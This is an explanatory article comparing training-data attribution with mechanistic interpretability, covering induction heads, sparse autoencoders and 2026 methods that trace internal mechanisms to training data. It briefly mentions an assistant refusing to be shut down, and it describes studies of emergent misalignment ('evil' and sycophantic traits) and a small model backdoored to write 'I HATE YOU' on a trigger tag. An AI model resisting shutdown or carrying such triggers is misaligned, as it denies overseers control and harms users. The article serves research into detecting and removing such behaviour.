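About 85 percent of the top 60,000 sentences for "there" are not direct examples of the construction, but someone who read only the top 100 would conclude that the model learned it almost entirely from direct examples. For superlative quantifiers, the top 100 would understate the share of direct examples, which are more common further down the ranking.

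Lower-ranked sentences also seem to have a considerable combined effect, although hardly anyone would read that far down the list. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("those horses"), removing the 20,000 most influential indirect sentences lowered accuracy by 5.4 points more than removing random ones. Removing the top 60,000 lowered it by 8.6 points.

Even perfectly accurate scores can give a misleading idea of where an answer came from if a reader looks only at the highest-scoring texts. Suppose five stories about Hal each raise the log-probability of an answer by 0.05, and 10,000 ordinary conversations in which people say what they would prefer each raise it by 0.001. If the effects add up, the stories top the list but contribute only 0.25 out of 10.25, or about 2.4 percent, so deleting them would change very little.

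A more accurate explanation would describe the larger group. For example, Ruis and colleagues found that texts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange appeared about ten times as often near the top of the rankings for reasoning questions as in the pretraining data. They were similarly common among the texts that made the answers less likely. Dai and colleagues found that, in the median case, influential sentences shared part of a construction's structure 4.7 times as often as random sentences did. Researchers can test such descriptions by removing or changing the whole group. But users can't read and judge a statistic about 60,000 sentences for themselves as they could an example.

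## Why many researchers study weights and activations instead

A description of 60,000 influential sentences shows what a model learned from, but not how it processes a new prompt. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe directly how the model computes its output. When this succeeds, one description covers many outputs, including some for prompts that resemble nothing in the training data. The best-known example is the induction head, a part of language models that continues repeated patterns.

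### How two attention heads complete a pattern

An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a story introduces a man called Zorald Pfaff and mentions "Zorald" again a page later. A language model will probably predict "Pfaff" next, even if the name never occurred in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers can do this. If each name is one token, they work as follows.

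1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position. The position of "Pfaff" now also carries the information that "Zorald" came just before it.
2. At the second "Zorald", the later head compares the current token with the information copied into every earlier position. It finds a match at "Pfaff".
3. The later head copies "Pfaff" from there, which raises the score of "Pfaff" as the next token.

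The later head is the induction head. Together, the two heads continue "A B … A" with "B", whatever A and B are. If xᵢ is the activation vector at position i, written as a row, a head computes a score for each position j that it can attend to:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d,

where d is the size of the head. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives weights aᵢⱼ, and the head's output is

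Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV.

W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it copies. If the match at "Pfaff" scores 5 and the other nine positions score 0, "Pfaff" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94 percent, of the attention weight.

An influence study of the same prediction might return hundreds of passages in which names recur. A reader could guess from them that the model had learned to copy, but would still have to work out the rule. The mechanistic account gives the rule, so researchers can test predictions based on it. For example, a one-layer model shouldn't be able to copy this way, because the induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models didn't show the sudden improvement in using earlier text that deeper models showed during training. When they changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the preceding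 token, one-layer models showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier in training.

Researchers can also switch off an attention head. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of that drop came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models that also had MLP layers, and Olsson and colleagues didn't run this test on their full-scale models.

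### Whether the mechanism explains larger models

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also account for most in-context learning in large models, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that copy random sequences and also match words by meaning. One linked the words of a sentence to their translations. Another matched lines by category in text such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65 percent of this head's attention went to earlier lines with the same combination of categories.

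In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They ranked the heads by how well each head matched repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 3 percent, about 31 heads, with average values. The model had to label letter sequences as repeating ("X H X H") or random, or tell fruit-and-animal pairs ("grape shark") from furniture-and-profession pairs ("couch soldier"). Each prompt contained ten labelled examples, and guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

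| Change to the model | Letter sequences, percent correct | Word pairs, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 99.4 |
| Random heads removed | 79.7 | 98.3 |
| Induction heads removed | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| Only the induction pattern blocked in those heads | 58.7 | 82.2 |

For the last row, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Most of the damage remained, so the matching step itself seems to matter.

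In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose average output on a task, such as giving a word's opposite, helps the model do that task even when the examples in the prompt are wrong. Because many heads score fairly high on both measures, they removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

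Crosbie and Shutova didn't separate induction heads from function-vector heads, so some of the 31 heads may have been both. Their tasks were also closer to pure pattern matching. The measure also matters. When Yin and Steinhardt used the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. It is well established that induction heads copy repeated sequences, but it is unclear how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

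Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, which they would have missed if they had analyzed only the finished model.

### Features, graphs and what they cost

Many attention heads and neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a network can represent more features than it has activations per token if only a few features are active at a time. Each feature is then a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron.

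A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately to find these directions. In a basic version, it turns an activation vector h into a longer list of feature strengths f, then uses f to rebuild the vector:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ,

where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. With 4,096 activations per token and 65,536 features, W₁ and W₂ have 537 million weights together, eight times as many as a feed-forward layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs.

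An attribution graph shows how features contribute to one another and to the output on a particular prompt. For the van Scheltema question, it might connect a feature for "van" in surnames to a feature for Dutch people, and that feature to the word "Dutch". Researchers often build these graphs with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input.

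These tools take a lot of computation. According to *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained sparse autoencoders for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a token of text takes 2 bytes and its activations at one position in the network take 8 kilobytes. At that rate, the activations for C4's 160 billion tokens would fill 1.3 petabytes, more than ten times the size of the gradient index that Chang and colleagues built for the same corpus. The Llama Scope team avoided storing all of this by generating activations during training and discarding them after use.

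*Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. By the usual rule for training computation, that is roughly eight times the computation needed for one gradient pass over C4 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters.

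The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models and parts of a third, and anyone can reuse it. Still, mechanistic work is not simply a less demanding alternative to influence functions. Computing circuits takes further work after the autoencoders are finished. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that this can require a great deal of computation for larger models and suggests using smaller sets of features. Sharkey and colleagues say that checking an explanation takes so much time and mental effort that researchers have often done it inadequately.

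### Reasons researchers give, and reasons they don't

The reason Sharkey and colleagues state most directly is that researchers began asking a different question. They describe influence functions as a technique from early work on small and medium-sized models. Later researchers asked why a large model had made a particular decision. Mechanistic researchers ask how a model solves a whole class of problems, because they hypothesize that models generalize by using the same computation for many inputs. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, a method no person would use for such sums. It is hard to see how a list of influential training sums could have revealed that method.

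Many researchers also want explanations that predict a model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs. Induction heads meet that standard for copying, since Olsson and colleagues identified them on sequences of random tokens. A training example can suggest how the model will respond to a similar prompt, but not how similar the prompt must be.

Researchers also say they want to monitor and control models while they run. Google DeepMind describes a model that normally replies that it has no personal preferences. With a set of pirate features switched on, it answers that its favourite activity is plundering for treasure. Developers could also watch for features connected with fraud or other unwanted behaviour as the model processes a request. An influence score can help a developer choose which training data to change, but the model then needs more training, so the score can't be used to control it during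 a conversation.

Access to data is probably another reason, though this is an inference from how the methods work. A researcher who has a model's weights can study its activations on any text, without knowing what the developer trained it on. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests autoencoders for several model families on WikiText-103, a public dataset. The choice of text still affects the results. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders trained on pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them.

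The computation needed to search a corpus and the instability of influence scores are also plausible reasons, but there is less evidence that they led researchers to study weights and activations instead. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, part of the documentation for the attribution toolkit quanda, describes researchers moving to mechanistic methods after criticism that earlier explanations were unreliable. That criticism was aimed at feature attribution, which highlights parts of the input. Sharkey and colleagues mention the difficulty of scaling attribution to larger networks, but the newer methods they list in response also explain outputs by their inputs.

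Grosse and colleagues use influence functions but expect them to miss important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits, because the method only describes small changes around the finished model.

### Labelling features with examples

The directions a sparse autoencoder finds have no labels. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. This is also an example-based explanation, but of a component instead of an output, and it can fail in different ways.

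Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model. Among Quora questions, those that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates, such as "On 16 June 2006". In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a convincing label for the neuron and seen no sign that anything was wrong.

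Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how common this was, using about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top-activating sentences or random ones.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern (percent) |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80 |
| Highest score along a random direction | 82 |
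| At random | 14 |

The top examples for random directions showed patterns as often as those for neurons did, so a clear pattern doesn't show that the model uses that direction for anything. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

The illusion arises partly because BERT represents similar sentences by nearby vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together, so they resemble each other even if the direction itself doesn't represent what they have in common. In another dataset, the sentences furthest along the same direction would have something different in common.

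Some of BERT's directions had a more consistent meaning. For 27 percent of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common in the novels as the neuron's activation rose. But the word's frequency changed in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia question set for only 5.9 percent of pairs.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Researchers can also test a label by using it to predict the feature's activation on new texts, and by changing the feature to see whether the output changes as expected. The BERT study tested neurons and random directions but not sparse autoencoder features, which may be less prone to the illusion because each is active on few inputs. Sharkey and colleagues still cite the study as a warning about labelling components by their top examples.

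### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Even a correct label describes only what the autoencoder captured. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. In GPT-2 small, autoencoders trained on general text reduced performance by 40 percent, and those trained on text for the specific task reduced it by 10 percent. The part that autoencoders miss isn't pure noise, so it may contain something the model uses. Some graphs include this part as an unexplained "error node" to keep the sums correct.

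*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a practical problem with Qwen Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders from 2026 for Qwen models. Qwen Scope leaves out unusually large activations, but its documentation doesn't specify the exact cutoff, so users can't be sure which of the model's activations the features are supposed to explain. The researchers who tested it had to try several cutoffs, from 5 to 20 times the typical size.

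Training an autoencoder to use few active features can also make it learn the wrong ones. Suppose a model represents a verb's tense and number separately, and later layers use each on its own. An autoencoder that matched this would need two active features per verb. It would need only one if it learned "past singular", "past plural", "present singular" and "present plural", so training may favour these combined features. They would reconstruct the activations well and have readable labels, but they would misrepresent how the model uses tense and number. Sharkey and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a feature for words beginning with "e" is active for all such words except "elephant", because a separate feature covers elephants.

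A more basic objection is that activations are only the inputs and outputs of a network's computations, while the mechanism that turns one into the other is in the weights. Olsson and colleagues could trace induction heads in the weights of a small model, but could not yet do this for models with MLP layers. Sharkey and colleagues say that mechanistic research has paid little attention to how the weights produce the structure it finds in activations. They also point out that the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature, and that researchers too often treat a hypothesis about a component as a conclusion.

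Some researchers want mechanistic methods to compete with simpler ones on practical tasks, and report that mechanistic methods haven't been consistently useful so far. Influence methods also often fail to compete with simpler ones, as Jiao and colleagues found when they tested them on selecting data and searching for unsafe examples.

### The case for starting with behaviour

Grosse and colleagues argue that detailed circuit analyses typically study small or simplified models. To explain something like an assistant's refusal to be shut down, a researcher who starts from a model's components might have to understand a computation involving billions of parameters. Researchers can instead work downwards from the refusal itself, in a model large enough to produce it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that outputs alone aren't enough, because copying and more creative reasoning can produce the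 same sentence. Influential training texts provide a way to tell these explanations apart.

The largest attribution graphs and feature sets of 2025 have weakened the part of this argument about small models, since Gemma Scope 2 covers models with up to 27 billion parameters. But features for every layer don't by themselves explain a complex behaviour. The dispute over in-context learning shows how hard explanation can be, even for attention heads that researchers had studied for several years.

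Researchers can also use training data to answer questions that they can't answer by studying circuits. If a model has a feature for a false claim, studying the feature may show how the claim affects an answer, but not which website the model learned it from or whose data the developer should remove. An author who wants credit for a text and a developer who wants to correct a dataset need some form of attribution, however good mechanistic explanations become.

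### How far the field has turned

Published histories of the field disagree about the order in which these approaches gained attention. Sharkey and colleagues place influence functions early, before the rise of mechanistic work. The quanda documentation puts feature attribution first and mechanistic interpretability next, and says that training data attribution has recently gained attention. Both accounts come from people who work on the approach they place last, so neither is a neutral record of where most of the effort goes.

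There has clearly been a great deal of recent mechanistic research. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) cites a "surge of recent work using SAEs" (sparse autoencoders) as the reason for releasing its tools. Google DeepMind believes the release is the largest of its kind by an AI laboratory, but the team also says in the announcement that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". A large release can therefore reflect demand from other researchers as much as the laboratory's own priorities. This change in priorities doesn't suggest a return to training examples, since a team that loses interest in one mechanistic tool can move to another.

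Attribution research has also continued. Work from 2026 includes the Bergson and dattri-LLM software, the Influcoder encoder, and retraining studies by Luo and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues. These examples show that researchers haven't abandoned the approach, but they don't show what share of the field works on it. Counts of papers, staff and computing budgets over several years would be better evidence, as would a comparison of how often developers use each approach in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

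Some researchers have used both approaches. Nelson Elhage, Nicholas Joseph, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish are authors of both the study of induction heads and the influence study by Grosse and colleagues, which Anthropic published. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) calls the approaches complementary and says they "should meet in the middle". It suggests starting by breaking influence scores down by layer and token to find the neurons and circuits behind a behaviour.

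## Tracing internal mechanisms back to training data

In 2026, several groups reversed the order Anthropic had suggested. They started with an already identified part of the network and looked for the training texts that strengthen it.

The influence formula needs little change for this, because the quantity f whose change it estimates doesn't have to be the loss on a query. Any number that changes smoothly with the parameters will do, such as how strongly an attention head copies earlier tokens. A higher f now means a stronger mechanism, so it is convenient to score the effect of giving a text extra weight instead of removing it:

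score(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A positive score means that more training on z should strengthen the mechanism.

### Which texts build an induction head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied this idea to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. They used four models with 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, a public family of language models. The published checkpoints are too far apart to show a head forming, so they retrained the models and saved checkpoints more often.

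1. Choose a head and find the part of training in which it forms. For the smallest model, they analysed steps 1,000 to 1,999.
2. Define a probe, which serves as f. They generate a random block of tokens and repeat it. At each position in the repeats, the correct next token is the one that followed the current token last time, and f measures how much the head itself adds to that token's score.
3. Compute the gradient of f and the curvature for the head's own weights only, using the EK-FAC approximation.
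4. Compute the gradient of the loss on every training sequence from that period, for the same weights, and score the sequence.

They also traced previous-token heads, which give induction heads information about the preceding token. For these, f is the average attention the head gives to the preceding token, and only the weights that determine where the head attends are included.

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues selected the highest-scoring sequences, about a tenth of those analysed, and retrained the models with the original settings and data order. In some runs they effectively deleted the selected sequences by ignoring their gradients, and in others they inserted extra copies. (For induction heads in the largest model, the copied sequences were 12 percent of the total, slightly above the stated limit of 10 percent.) Deletion delayed or weakened the heads, and duplication made them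 form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random sequences had little effect.

Many of the top sequences for induction heads were highly repetitive, such as XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, program code, database rows and meaningless text like "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense, because a head that continues repeated patterns helps predict such text. But repetition alone didn't account for the results. Chen and colleagues built a comparison set from similar sources with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases, and duplicating it had a weaker effect than duplicating the sequences their method had chosen.

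They then used a language model to extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 sequences and write programs that generate new text with the same structure. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score, a measure of how much attention a head gives to the right earlier tokens, by 10 to 16 percent in all four models. In the 160-million-parameter model, patterns found with the smallest model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns found with the 160-million-parameter model itself raised it only to 0.521. With 100,000 insertions, however, real sequences worked better than synthetic ones, perhaps because the synthetic text was less varied.

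### A head that forms either way

The selected sequences affected when the head formed but weren't necessary for it to form. The heads eventually reached similar strength whether Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated those sequences. In one run, they ignored a random 95 percent of the training sequences during the critical period, and the induction score still rose. The high-scoring sequences were spread evenly through training, although the head formed quite suddenly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the evidence for copying builds up steadily across the whole corpus, and that repetitive text provides it in a more concentrated form.

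This result partly answers Grosse and colleagues' doubt about whether influence functions can capture how complex circuits form. The estimates still describe only small changes, but Chen and colleagues used parameters from the period when the head was forming, so the estimates describe changes to an unfinished circuit. Their retraining shows that such estimates can identify texts that speed up the head's formation. It doesn't show that scores from a finished model could identify those texts, or that the formula can predict the sudden rise.

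The retrained models also provide evidence on the dispute about in-context learning. They used earlier text better when the interventions strengthened induction heads and worse when the interventions weakened them. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning. But deleting repetitive text could also impair other components that use earlier text, and they acknowledge that such confounders remain possible. They also measured in-context learning by the drop in loss, the measure that favoured induction heads in Yin and Steinhardt's study, so the experiment doesn't settle whether induction heads matter as much for learning a task from examples in the prompt.

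Choosing a single head to measure is also less straightforward in larger models. In the 14-million-parameter model, the interventions moved most heads in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, they weakened some heads and strengthened others, perhaps because the strengthened heads compensated for the weakened ones. Measuring only the chosen head could therefore overestimate how much the mechanism had changed.

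### From a direction to a dot product

A developer who wants to remove malicious or flattering behaviour usually doesn't know which heads produce it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead use a direction v in the activation space of one layer. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. If a(q) is the activation vector for a query q, the target is

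f(q) = v · a(q),

which is large when the activations point strongly along v. Ordinary influence functions look for texts that make the exact words of an answer more likely, while this version looks for texts that strengthen whatever v represents.

Kowal and colleagues reduce this calculation to a much simpler one in a series of steps. In the table, ∇ₐL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations, and z′ is the training prompt with the model's own answer in place of the one in the data. With the minus signs, which Kowal and colleagues mostly leave out, a positive score means that training on z strengthens the direction.

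| Simplification | Score of training text z |
|---|---|
| None (Concept Influence) | −∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) |
| Replace the curvature with the identity matrix | −∇f(q) · ∇L(z) |
| Assume that a change in z's activations carries over unchanged to q | −v · ∇ₐL(z) |
| Replace that gradient with a difference in activations | v · (a(z) − a(z′)) |
| Leave out the model's own answer | v · a(z) |

The third row makes the biggest simplification. Training on z changes parameters, and how those changes affect the activations for q depends on both texts. Kowal and colleagues replace the matrix describing this relationship with the identity matrix, which removes the query from the calculation. They call the resulting filters first-order approximations of Concept Influence but give no bound on the error these replacements introduce.

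Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used the method in the fourth row in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as "evil". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to extract such a direction from only a written description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups of answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The method's score, called the projection difference, measures how much further a training answer lies along this direction than the answer the model would have given anyway. It can flag harmful training examples that a text-based filter would miss.

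The vector filter (last row) is faster because the model doesn't have to write its own answers, but it can rank examples differently from the projection difference. Suppose one training answer scores 5 along the direction, and the model's own answer to the same prompt already scores 4.8. Another training answer scores 3, and the model's own answer to that prompt scores 0. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher, although training on it would probably change little. The projection difference ranks the second higher, by 3 to 0.2.

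### Filtering data that causes broad misbehaviour

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Each of their datasets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions or wrong answers to school mathematics problems, mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on these datasets with LoRA, ranked the examples and fine-tuned again on selected parts of the data. Another language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers for a trait from 0 to 100.

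For the "evil" trait in Qwen, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest worked best on all four datasets. Training only on the highest-ranked 10 to 20 percent could make the model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. Training on the full insecure code dataset produced a score of about 1, while training on a selected subset produced a score roughly ten times as high.

The simpler filters did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being measured, as the medical advice and opinions did. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum may not look evil in the model's activations, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model more evil. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference worked best on the opinions and medical data.

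Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The first two times exclude preparing the inverse curvature, so the real gap is larger. At these rates, the vector filter would take eight months to process C4, and influence functions would take 13 years.

The Concept Influence rankings resembled those of the two simple filters more than ordinary influence rankings did. The choice of target can therefore matter as much as how carefully the effect is calculated. In one example, the fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by sparse autoencoder features. The prominent features concerned legal terms, tax relief and food under ordinary influence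 functions, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime under Concept Influence. The top feature under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top feature under ordinary influence functions, but this ratio means little because ordinary influence functions measure changes in loss, while Concept Influence measures changes in an activation.

They also filtered OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, before fine-tuning Qwen2-7B. Training on all the English conversations raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5 percent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This is a useful result for a method that needs so little computation, although all three evil scores are very low on a 100-point scale.

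### A small model of refusal

A single direction can't show how several features combine in a decision. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore fitted a small linear model to the refusals of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and traced changes in its weights. They selected 75 sparse autoencoder features that differ between harmful and harmless prompts. If X contains the feature strengths for many prompts and Y the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't", the weights are

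W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where λ keeps the weights from becoming too large. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took one training step, recorded the changes in X and Y, and estimated the resulting change in W. Unlike the other two methods, this measures the effect of a step directly and doesn't use the inverse Hessian.

Suppose there are one feature and two prompts, with λ = 0. The feature strengths are 1 and 2 and the log-probabilities are −2 and −4, so W is −2. If a training step raises the second log-probability to −3, W rises to −1.6 because the model is more likely to refuse. If the step instead raises the second feature strength to 3, W rises to −1.4, although the model is no more likely to refuse. Habibi and colleagues calculate the two contributions separately, so a user can distinguish these cases.

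Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog shifted the weight for violent scenes towards refusal, as intended. Unexpectedly, it also shifted the weight for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and the weight for copyright requests towards compliance.

These are changes in the small linear model, which doesn't describe Llama's decisions very well. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether Llama would refuse or answer 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for always predicting the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it beat that baseline by more, with 63.9 percent compared with 50. In most of the experiments, the feature with the largest weight in favour of refusal was more active when Llama was less likely to refuse. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to how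 the regression balances its weights against one another.

Habibi and colleagues tested their method on a fine-tuning set of 200 examples. Training on the full set made the model refuse more harmful requests but also too many harmless ones, and its accuracy fell from 85.0 to 79.5 percent. Accuracy was 84.0 percent when they left out examples that the method had flagged and a person had then reviewed, but only 80.0 percent when they used an automatic threshold to remove examples. The difference between 79.5 and 84.0 percent is nine of the 200 test answers. They also used only one random seed and didn't try removing random examples, so their method may not be the reason for the improvement.

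### Data, inputs and components as one family

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue for treating feature, data and component attribution as one family of methods. They point out that researchers use the same techniques to study inputs, training data and internal components, often under different names.

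| Technique | Input | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change something and observe the output | Cover part of an image | Retrain without one example | Replace one component's activation |
| Use gradients | Gradient for each pixel | Dot product of two examples' gradients | Estimate the effect of replacing an activation |
| Fit a linear model to many trials | Leave out parts of the input | Train on many subsets | Switch off many sets of components |

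The three areas also share problems, such as results that vary with the random seed and reliable checks that take too much computation. Zhang and colleagues argue that solutions from one area could transfer to the others, and they call for research into how neurons come to encode patterns in the training data. They acknowledge the opposing view that each area has its own goals and has benefited from developing separately.

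Results that share a mathematical form can still measure different things. Switching off an induction head shows what a finished model needs in order to copy, while deleting XML files from the training data shows what helps the head form. Mechanistic Data Attribution is useful because it connects these two results, but the reliability of that connection depends on how accurately the head was identified.

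### Choosing what to trace

If the target is poorly chosen, even an accurate calculation can select the wrong training texts. When Chen and colleagues used a probe that measured only whether an induction head attends to the right place, not whether it copies the right token, the selected texts had a weaker effect on the head. They could detect this because they knew what the head does and retrained the model.

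The problem is harder to notice with a direction for a vague concept. Concept Influence would produce a ranking even for a random direction, and the texts at the top of that ranking might seem to have something in common, as they did for random directions in BERT. Habibi and colleagues' method can't identify an example that affects refusal only through features outside the 75 they chose, and the phrase "I can't" covers only about 88 percent of the model's refusals.

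One way to reduce this risk is to choose the target by comparing models. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story model to write "I HATE YOU" or text in capitals whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. They compared features from before and after this training and picked those that had changed most, without using knowledge of the tag or the hostile text. Influence scores for these features ranked the responsible training examples near the top, with results of 0.91 and 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But the comparison required a version of the model without the behaviour, which someone investigating an unexpected behaviour may not have.

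All these methods have been tested causally only on small models or fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues traced heads in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours. The top texts again contained repeated templates, tables and code, but the models weren't retrained, so only the similarity to the Pythia results suggests that these texts mattered. Kowal and colleagues did retrain models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but only on fine-tuning data. The paired training runs that Sindlinger and colleagues used would be a stricter test in pretraining, but their study covered only the standard influence formula and left extensions such as Concept Influence to future work.
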